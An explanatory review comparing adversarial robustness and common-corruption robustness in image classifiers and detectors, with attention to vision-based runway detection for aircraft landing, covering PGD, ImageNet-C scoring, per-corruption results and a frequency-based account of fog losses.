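# Does Adversarial Robustness Help Aircraft Vision in Bad Weather, Poor Light and with Degraded Cameras?

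## What are the two kinds of robustness, and how is each measured?

Vision-based landing guides an aircraft to a runway by finding the runway in camera images. It serves as a backup when GPS or the instrument landing system (radio beams that mark the approach path) degrades or fails. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes how a neural network uses the image to output a box around the runway, a confidence score and the image positions of several keypoints on the runway. A geometric solver then pairs those points with their known coordinates on the ground to compute the aircraft's position, so errors in the keypoints cause errors in the position.

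Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to withstand image changes that an attacker has calculated to make that particular network fail. For example, on final approach, the last straight stretch before touchdown, an attacker with access to the camera's image could shift its pixel values by amounts a pilot would hardly notice. Corruption robustness is the ability to withstand degradations that nobody chose to fool the network, such as noise, blur, compression artifacts, or fog that washes out the contrast between the asphalt and the grass. Researchers call these common corruptions.

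Researchers differ on which kind of robustness deserves more attention. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists adversarial attack, but not weather, among three significant challenges for deep-learning runway detectors. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, argue that corruptions matter more in many practical applications, since a self-driving car should behave the same in hail or with a few defective sensor pixels. Adversarial training is a common defense against attacks. Whether it also helps in fog depends partly on how one scores each kind of robustness, and the two scores have little in common.

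### Adversarial robustness: the worst case in a small ball

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, with three color values per pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The radius, ε, is the limit on that size. All images within distance ε of the original form a "ball" around it, and a perturbation that stays inside the ball is called norm-bounded.

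*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed radii. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the radius is 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it is 4/255 in L∞. Color values are usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. An L∞ limit lets the attacker alter the whole picture but no part of it by much, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. The two limits are not interchangeable, because moving all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit.

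Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For each image, the inner maximization searches for the permitted δ that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses over all the training images.

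Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD, for the L∞ norm, is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ shows whether slightly increasing each color value in the image would raise or lower the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. The attacker moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. The full attack repeats this step several times from a random starting point within the same limit. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) explains that, for the L2 norm, the attacker divides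 the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. A single step with α equal to ε is the fast gradient sign method, which only doubles the computation needed for training. In either case, the engineer replaces the training images with their perturbed versions and updates the weights as usual.

No one has proved that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that much worse points are hard to reach by following gradients, though they acknowledge that isolated ones could exist.

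The resulting score, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. An image counts as a failure if even one δ in the ball causes a misclassification, however unlikely that δ would be by chance. Robust accuracy is usually infeasible to compute exactly, but an attack gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more misclassifications, and a mathematical certificate gives a lower bound. The certified radius of an image is the perturbation size within which a certificate proves that the network's output stays constant. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds, from AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous ones.

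The choice of radius is disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of them, which would make the standard test unrealistically strong. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Robust accuracy measured within a given radius guarantees nothing about images outside it.

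### Corruption robustness: the average over fifteen degradations

The standard test for corruptions comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote fifteen programs that degrade an image and applied each, at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation photographs. The result, ImageNet-C, holds 75 degraded versions of the test set. The corruptions fall into four groups:

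- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C applies the same design to CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these images, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles degradations it was not trained on. For tuning, they provide four corruptions separate from the fifteen, one per group.

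There are two common ways to turn the results into one number. Corruption accuracy is plain accuracy averaged over all types and severities. Mean corruption error (mCE) first corrects for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. With E the error rate of the network under test at severity s of corruption c,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

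Scores are relative to AlexNet, an older image classifier whose score is set at 100%, and lower is better. AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of the foggy images on average. ResNet-50, a newer and widely used network, has a corruption error of 66% for fog, which means it misclassifies about 54% of those images. Its mCE over all fifteen corruption types is 76.7%, which is also a ratio to AlexNet, not the share of images it misclassifies.

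A network can also lower its mCE by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Its error on clean images is much lower than AlexNet's, but its error rises slightly more when the images degrade. Subtracting clean error matters for adversarial training, which often changes clean accuracy as well.

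Unlike robust accuracy, both scores average over corruptions drawn at random. A program picks each fog pattern by chance instead of searching for the most harmful one. A network could misclassify every image in the densest fog and lose at most 1.3 percentage points of corruption accuracy, since severity-5 fog is one of 75 equally weighted combinations of corruption type and severity. The equal weights are a convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur at their real-world frequency, which varies by place. Snow, for example, is more common in Oslo than in Dubai. An aviation developer who wanted realistic weights would have to start from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for runway detection, published landing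 pipelines rarely describe their ODDs in detail.

Corruptions are also far larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues found that the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C have L2 norms about ten times their training radius of 0.1. For ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues give the standard deviation of the mildest Gaussian noise as 0.08, which works out to an L2 norm of about 31 on a 224-by-224-pixel image. The largest perturbation allowed by an L∞ radius of 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 6. So if adversarial training helps with corruptions, its benefit must extend to changes much larger than those used in training.

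### Which flying conditions the benchmarks include

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their list for everyday photographs. Some of it carries over to an aircraft camera rather well.

| Condition on approach | Counterpart among the fifteen |
|---|---|
| Fog | Fog |
| Falling snow | Snow |
| Ice crystals on the lens or window | Frost |
| Changing daylight | Brightness |
| Flat, low-contrast scenes | Contrast |
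| Poor focus, vibration, rapid closing on the runway | Defocus, motion and zoom blur |
| Sensor noise in dim light | Gaussian and shot noise |
| Compressed video | JPEG compression |
| Rain | None |
| Sun glare | None |
| Night | None |
| Dirt or water on the lens | None (an extra corruption, "spatter", imitates it) |

The lack of night scenes is the easiest gap to overlook, because the benchmark includes noise and brightness changes, which reproduce some features of a dark scene. But a runway at night is mostly a pattern of lights on a black background, and adding noise to a daytime photograph does not produce one. The benchmark's spatter corruption does imitate rain or mud on a lens, but it is one of four extra corruptions meant for tuning, so it is not included in the standard averages.

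He, Ding and colleagues (2023) built a partial aerial version in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*. They applied all nineteen corruptions, including spatter, to DOTA, a dataset of overhead images, and added cloud between the camera and the ground, which ordinary photographs seldom contain. Their images show ships, vehicles and sports fields from above, unlike a landing camera's view of a runway ahead.

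### Scores for detectors

Accuracy suits a network that names the one object in a picture, but a runway detector must also locate the runway. Location is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Average precision, as Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) define it in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, counts a box as correct when its IoU exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. It is the area under the curve of precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found) as the required confidence varies. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the object classes and, as *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) notes, often over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 as well.

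*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) measures corruption robustness in detectors by averaging this precision over the fifteen corruptions and five severities. The result is called mean performance under corruption. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives the relative performance. One of the paper's detectors fell from 36.4 to 12.2 on street scenes with many small objects, so it kept about a third of its performance. He and colleagues use the same two measures.

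At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box that overlaps the runway by half passes, but keypoints that far out of place would give a poor position estimate. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of mAP that accounts for statistical guarantees on the box's location. *VerifIoU* (2024) measures a detector's worst-case robustness by computing the lowest IoU that a range of small image changes could cause. For a toy runway detector and a very slight brightness change, that guaranteed minimum fell to 0.34 on one image of a landing approach. The instability appeared when the aircraft was too far from the runway.

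### Synthetic corruptions and real conditions

ImageNet-C's images are synthetic, made by a program that degrades clean photographs. Because the scene and its label stay the same when fog is added, any drop in accuracy comes from the fog alone. With real photographs, the scene changes along with the weather, since wet roads reflect headlights and traffic thins out in snow. This creates a broader distribution shift, meaning a difference between the network's training data and the data it is used on. Real images with matching labels can also be hard to get. He and colleagues could not easily find labeled aerial images with cloud cover, so they extracted clouds from real satellite pictures and pasted them onto clean ones.

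Michaelis and colleagues tested on both synthetically corrupted images and real conditions. For the real conditions, they trained a detector on clear daytime driving footage and tested it in rain, in snow and at night. They conclude that better scores on synthetic corruptions go with better performance in real bad weather. However, Kireev and colleagues cite earlier work in which gains on synthetic shifts did not necessarily transfer to real ones, though they also cite a counterexample for blur.

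The fog severity levels in ImageNet-C have no physical unit, which further limits their use for aviation. A score at severity 3, for example, cannot be compared with the visibility minimum for an approach. Michaelis and colleagues also used Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes whose artificial fog has a stated attenuation coefficient of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 per meter. By the usual rule of thumb (visibility is about three divided by the coefficient), those correspond to visibilities of roughly 600, 300 and 150 meters.

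## Does adversarial training raise average accuracy on corrupted images?

Adversarial training can raise average accuracy on corrupted images when the images are small and the training radius is small. On CIFAR-10, the best radius raises corruption accuracy by almost nine points. On larger ImageNet photographs, the best gain is about one point, and ready-made networks trained to withstand attacks score ten points lower than ordinary ones. These results date from 2019 to 2021 and at first seemed contradictory.

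### Early reports of gains

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a gain from adversarial logit pairing in the paper that introduced the benchmarks. This form of adversarial training also pushes the network to give an image and its perturbed copy similar raw scores for each class. According to Rusak and colleagues, the gain appeared on Tiny ImageNet-C, a version of the benchmark with smaller images. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that attackers had already found ways around this defense, and later work found that it did not increase adversarial robustness. So a training method invented against attacks can help with corruptions, but this result does not link the two kinds of robustness, because the network was not robust to attacks.

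Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a reason to expect a link. Suppose the boundary between the images a network gets right and those it gets wrong is flat near some photograph. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the photograph many times, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. The L2 distance from the clean photograph to the nearest misclassified image is then

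$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest error is more than twenty times closer than the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step runs almost parallel to the boundary and rarely crosses it, while an attacker goes straight toward it. Pushing the boundary further from the photograph should therefore help against both noise and attacks.

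Ford and colleagues tested this formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using PGD to search for the nearest error, and most images fell close to the predicted line. They also tested defenses that other researchers had since broken, mostly methods that clean up the image before classification, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. These results are decent evidence for a link between robustness to attacks and robustness to noise, but much weaker evidence about fog or blur, where Ford and colleagues call the relationship more complicated.

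On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released, which used a radius of 8/255. It scored 80.9%, against 76.3% for a standard network. They could not run the same test on ImageNet because no robust network was publicly available. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network did worse in strong Gaussian noise, scoring 78.2% against 96.9% for the standard one. Ford and colleagues explain this as a special case, in which the network seems to have learned to round each pixel toward black or white. This cancels small changes without moving the boundary in the way the formula assumes.

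### Losses on ImageNet-C

Rusak and colleagues ran the missing ImageNet test a year later. They took networks that other groups had trained and compared them with standard networks of the same design.

| Network | Training | ImageNet-C accuracy | Without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 45.0% | 47.9% |
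| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| AlexNet | Standard | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2% | 23.1% |

Both ResNets lost about ten points, with the largest drops on fog and contrast. Universal adversarial training, which defends against a single perturbation that fools the network on many images, raised AlexNet's accuracy by about one point. That gain came from the noise corruptions, and without them accuracy fell slightly. Rusak and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate on a corrupted version of MNIST. They concluded that robustness to attacks does not imply robustness to corruptions.

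The two papers differ in dataset, image size and network, any of which might explain why one found a gain and the other a loss. Both used adversarially trained networks as released by other groups, so neither shows whether a different radius would have changed the result.

### The effect of the radius

Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of L∞ radii and measured their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Standard training gave 74.6%, a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. The network most resistant to attacks was therefore not the most accurate on corrupted images. Clean accuracy falls as the radius grows, and Kireev and colleagues argue that beyond a certain point this lowers accuracy on corrupted images too.

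The same curve appears with L2 perturbations, where they published the average for each radius:

| L2 radius | Corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% |
| 1 | 73.7% |

Even a radius of 0.01 raises average accuracy by 3.6 points. The peak is broad and lies well below the radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for attacks. The best radius varies by corruption, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise, so a developer who weighted the corruptions by how often they occur on approach could find a different best radius overall.

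The gain grows with corruption severity, from 3.5 points at severity 1 to 13.9 points at severity 5 for an L2 radius of 0.1. A much larger Wide ResNet, a design Ford and colleagues also used, improved about as much as ResNet-18, from 75.6% to 85.5%.

The result is less settled at 8/255, the radius researchers use most. Kireev and colleagues found a loss of just under one point, while Ford and colleagues found a gain of almost five. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network and the training settings. The test sets also differ slightly, because Ford and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Whether adversarial training at this radius raises or lowers average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C therefore depends on details of the experiment. At smaller radii, the gain is large enough that such details matter much less.

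Tuning the radius helps far less on larger images. Training at many radii on all of ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class at full image size. The standard network reached 47.5% accuracy on the corrupted version, compared with 47.7% for the best L∞ network and 48.4% for the best L2 network. The L2 network was slightly less accurate than the standard one at severities 1 and 2, but 2.5 points more accurate at severity 5.

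A gain this small needs some care because of how Kireev and colleagues chose the radius. For each method, they trained a network at every radius on a list and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the fifteen test corruptions. The ImageNet-100 list for L∞ went down to 0.01/255, which is close to standard training. Picking the best of several networks, some of them nearly standard, will rarely produce a loss and will often produce a small gain by luck. To check for this, they chose the radius again using only the four validation corruptions. The radius changed in only one case, L∞ training on ImageNet-100, and the test accuracy there stayed the same. They point out that the validation corruptions belong to the same families as the test ones. The check makes overfitting to the fifteen corruptions unlikely, but it cannot show that the same radius would suit rain or glare.

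The radius probably explains much of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10-C, it accounts for the difference between a gain of about eight points and a small loss, and on ImageNet-100 a tuned radius avoids any loss. But Kireev and colleagues did not retrain the ImageNet networks that Rusak and colleagues had tested, so it is an inference that the radius caused those ten-point losses. Even if that inference is right, a smaller radius has so far done little more on large images than avoid a loss of accuracy.

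For the same networks, adversarial training did not raise accuracy on two other kinds of distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that are hard because of unusual backgrounds or hidden objects, the standard network scored 5.9%, the L2 network 5.5% and the L∞ network 5.0%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, all three scored 33.2%.

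All the networks in these experiments are convolutional, which means they scan the image with small filters, and their designs date from 2016 or earlier. None is a vision transformer, a newer design that compares patches across the whole image, and none started from a model pretrained on a very large image collection. The lack of pretraining may matter more, since Kireev and colleagues cite work in which pretraining on a very large set of captioned images substantially improved robustness to corruptions. Adversarial training might add less to the robustness of a network pretrained this way, or might reduce it, but these experiments did not test that.

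### How much of the loss is lost clean accuracy?

A network that misclassifies more clean images will usually misclassify more corrupted ones too. Rusak and colleagues suggest treating clean accuracy as an upper bound on ImageNet-C accuracy. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5% on clean images, against 75.2% for the standard network, so its lower clean accuracy might explain part of its ten-point loss on corrupted images.

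*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) compares another pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its adversarially trained network is probably the one that Ford and colleagues tested, since the scores on all fifteen corruptions agree to within a tenth of a point. The gains in the two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

| Comparison | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Points lost |
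|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues | Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 20.5 |
| | L2 radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, *A Fourier Perspective* | Standard | 96.3% | 77.3% | 19.0 |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues | Standard | 86.6% | 47.5% | 39.1 |
| | L2, best radius | 86.3% | 48.4% | 37.9 |
| ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues | Standard | 75.2% | 39.2% | 36.0 |
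| | Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 31.4 |

In all four comparisons, corruption lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by fewer points than the standard network's. This includes the ResNet-50 that did so badly on ImageNet-C. It scored low there because it was already less accurate on clean images.

The ResNet-50 result looks different when corrupted accuracy is measured as a share of clean accuracy. The standard network keeps 52% of its clean accuracy under corruption. If the adversarially trained network had kept the same share, it would have scored 31.5% on corrupted images, but it scored 29.1%. By this measure, about three quarters of the ten-point loss comes from lower clean accuracy and the rest from lower corruption robustness. Neither calculation is obviously the right one, so it is hard to say whether the adversarially trained network is more or less robust to corruption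 as such, though it is clearly less accurate on corrupted images.

A runway detector should be judged first on its accuracy in corrupted conditions. A detector that misses one runway in three in both clear air and fog loses no accuracy in fog, but it is still too unreliable to use for landing. Kireev and colleagues make a similar point about relative mCE, which subtracts clean error. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image gets a perfect score of zero.

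The best test would compare networks with equal clean accuracy, and the tuned networks come close to that. On ImageNet-100, the L2 network loses 0.3 points on clean images and gains 0.9 on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10, it loses 1.5 and gains 8.8. So adversarial training has a benefit separate from its effect on clean accuracy, but that benefit is substantial only on the small CIFAR-10 images.

### When average accuracy and mCE disagree

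In *A Fourier Perspective*, the adversarially trained network has a higher average accuracy than the standard one (81% against 77%) but a worse mean corruption error (108 against 100). Both scores come from the same predictions on the same images. The mean corruption error is measured relative to the standard network instead of AlexNet, so the standard network scores 100 by definition.

Brightness shows how this happens. The standard network classifies 95% of the brightened images correctly and the adversarially trained one 87%, so error rises from 5% to 13%:

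$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{brightness}} = \frac{100-87}{100-95} = \frac{13}{5} = 2.6$$

The brightness error ratio is 2.55 when calculated from unrounded figures. On glass blur, the adversarially trained network has an error of 20%, compared with 43% for the standard network, a ratio of 0.46. In average accuracy, the glass blur gain of 23 points is almost three times the size of the brightness loss of 8 points. In the mCE, the brightness loss adds 1.55 to the sum of the ratios, while the glass blur gain removes only 0.54. A ratio cannot fall below zero, but it can rise a long way when the reference network makes few errors. Losses on easy corruptions therefore raise the mCE much more than gains on hard ones lower it.

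Whether the adversarially trained network counts as an improvement depends on very few corruptions. It has the lower error on eight of the fifteen. If brightness is left out, its mCE falls to about 98, which is an improvement. The same happens if fog is left out instead. Its higher error on brightened images comes almost entirely from its lower clean accuracy, since it scores 87.25% on clean images and 87.05% on brightened ones.

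Average accuracy and mCE also disagree in the results from Kireev and colleagues. They did not use mCE on CIFAR-10 because no standard AlexNet exists for that dataset, but it can be calculated from their published accuracy for each corruption and radius, with their standard network as the reference. At an L2 radius of 0.5, average accuracy rises from 74.6% to 79.4%, but mCE is about 110, worse than the 100 for standard training. At a radius of 0.1, mCE is about 80, and both scores clearly improve. On CIFAR-10-C, the choice of score matters most at large radii, where clean accuracy has already fallen.

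The ratios cannot grow that large when AlexNet is the reference. AlexNet misclassifies more than half of the brightened ImageNet images, so even a network that got every one wrong would have a ratio below 1.8. Using the accuracies that Rusak and colleagues report for each corruption, the mCE is about 89 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 77 for the standard one. The adversarially trained network does worse on ImageNet-C by both measures.

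Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the image files differ. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, which adds slight compression to every corruption. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained with Gaussian noise on images with the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% correctly when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files, though a person can barely see the difference. Comparisons between two networks in the same paper avoid this problem.

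### Confidence on corrupted images

A landing system can reject a detection when the network's confidence is low, but this only protects the aircraft if confidence falls when accuracy does. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kireev and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error. They grouped a classifier's predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. A perfectly calibrated network scores zero.

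On CIFAR-10-C, the standard network's calibration error was 16.6%, and it tended to be overconfident. Adversarial training at 1/255 reduced the error to 10.8%, and L2 adversarial training at 0.1 reduced it to 10.5%. The improvement remained after temperature rescaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw scores by one constant. With the constant fitted on clean images, the standard network's error was 11.3% and the L2 network's was 5.8%. On clean images, adversarial training made calibration slightly worse, raising the error from 2.9% to 3.7% for the L2 network.

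The larger images again gave a weaker result. On the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, L2 training reduced calibration error from 10.0% to 9.4%, but after rescaling there was no improvement (6.5% against 6.4%). L∞ training raised the error to 12.4%, or 10.9% after rescaling. These results do not fit the paper's general statement that adversarial training improves calibration on corrupted images.

Calibration error should also be read alongside accuracy, because on CIFAR-10-C it kept falling as the L∞ radius grew, even at radii where corruption accuracy was getting worse. Kireev and colleagues expected this, since a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. These measurements cover only classifiers, so a runway detector's confidence score would need its own test.

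## Why does the effect differ between noise, compression and fog?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers much worse in fog and usually better on JPEG-compressed images. Averaging over all the corruptions in a benchmark hides both effects. Rusak and colleagues published the accuracy on each corruption for the two ImageNet networks that lost ten points on average. Fog and contrast account for about half of the total loss.

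| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Brightness | 68.0% | 51.1% | 71.2% | 58.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Snow | 32.5% | 24.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
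| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |

Lower clean accuracy cannot explain this pattern. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 61% of its clean accuracy in fog, compared with 10% for the adversarially trained one. On JPEG images, the standard network keeps 71% and the adversarially trained one keeps 93%. Universal adversarial training also lowers AlexNet's accuracy in fog, from 18.1% to 4.3%, and raises it on JPEG images, from 39.4% to 47.1%.

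Rusak and colleagues do not state the radius that the other groups used to train these networks. The ResNet-50 was robust to small attacks: an L∞ attack of radius 0.001 (about a quarter of 1/255) lowered its accuracy only from 60.5% to 58.5%, while the standard network fell from 75.2% to 18.1%. Its clean accuracy was 14.7 points below the standard network's, which suggests a much larger training radius than the ones Kireev and colleagues chose on ImageNet-100, where clean accuracy barely changed.

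### Fog accuracy at small radii

A smaller radius reduces the fog loss but does not remove it. Kireev and colleagues give the accuracy on each CIFAR-10-C corruption for a range of L2 radii:

| L2 radius | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 88.5% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 86.7% | 72.3% | 59.6% | 86.0% |
| 0.1 | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% | 90.2% |
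| 0.5 | 61.5% | 50.5% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 44.0% | 78.4% | 81.5% |

At a radius of 0.1, which gave the best average, the network gains 36 points on Gaussian noise and 11 on JPEG images. It loses 11 points in fog and 13 on contrast, although its clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. Brightness is the only other corruption on which it does worse than the standard network, by about a point. No tested radius improves accuracy in fog, so standard training is the best of these options for a developer who cares mostly about fog.

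One variant, AdvProp, nearly avoids the fog loss. It trains on both clean and perturbed images and passes them through separate normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In the same experiments, it scored 88.2% in fog, almost level with standard training, and 82.9% on average, but it still lost about eight points on contrast. The fog loss therefore depends partly on how the network combines clean and perturbed images during training.

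The damage also grows as the fog gets denser. In the lightest fog on CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested scored 86.8%, against 94.9% for a standard network, a gap close to the one on clean images. In the densest fog it scored 44.2%, against 76.6%. For the contrast corruption, the gap widened from 8 points at the lowest severity to 30 at the highest.

### The frequency account

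The most widely cited explanation comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. It uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns of evenly spaced light and dark stripes that add up to the original image. Wide stripes are low frequencies and carry haze, shading and large areas of color. Stripes one or two pixels wide are high frequencies and carry fine texture and pixel noise.

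To find where each corruption lies in this spectrum, the researchers subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted copy, took the Fourier transform of the difference and averaged its size at each frequency. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the researchers use "high" and "low" relative to photographs. Gaussian noise counts as high-frequency by this standard because it spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. Many kinds of blur also count as high-frequency because they remove or alter fine detail. Fog and contrast corruptions mostly change low frequencies.

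The second step is to find which frequencies each network is sensitive to, using a Fourier heat map. The researchers built it as follows:

1. Choose one frequency and make a stripe pattern that contains only that frequency.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed L2 norm, which was 4 for CIFAR-10, and add it to each of 1,000 test images. The sign is random, and each color channel gets its own copy.
3. Record the network's error rate on these images.
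4. Color one cell of a grid according to that error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the center, and repeat for every other frequency.

The standard CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies and worse at the very lowest ones. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise showed the same pattern.

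The researchers then repeated the comparison with random noise restricted to a band of frequencies and scaled to an L2 norm of 8. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two. In high-frequency bands, it did much worse than them.

These measurements suggest how adversarial training could cause the loss of accuracy in fog. A photograph has little energy at high frequencies, so a small perturbation can easily mask its fine detail. A network trained to give the right answer despite such perturbations does better if it relies on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog changes.

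The researchers also tested this idea without adversarial training by putting a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of an ordinary network. If reliance on low frequencies causes the losses, this network should show them too.

| CIFAR-10-C corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
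| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 84.1% |

The filter alone produces the same direction of change on all six corruptions. This is the best evidence for the account because the filter changes only the network's access to high frequencies.

On ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter, which removes only some of the lowest frequencies, raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on the contrast corruption from 44.5% to 49.1%. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on clean images and five on Gaussian noise. Relying less on the lowest frequencies can therefore help in fog, at least for a standard network on synthetic fog.

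The account fits adversarially trained ImageNet networks less well. Their accuracy on defocus blur drops by 17 points for the ResNet-50 and 23 for the ResNet-152, whereas the account would predict a gain because blur mainly affects fine detail. The ResNet-50 also loses accuracy on all three kinds of noise. Its lower clean accuracy does not explain this loss, because it keeps 34% of that accuracy on Gaussian noise, while the standard network keeps 39%. *A Fourier Perspective* tested no adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, only networks with standard training, noise training, filters or automatically chosen image transformations.

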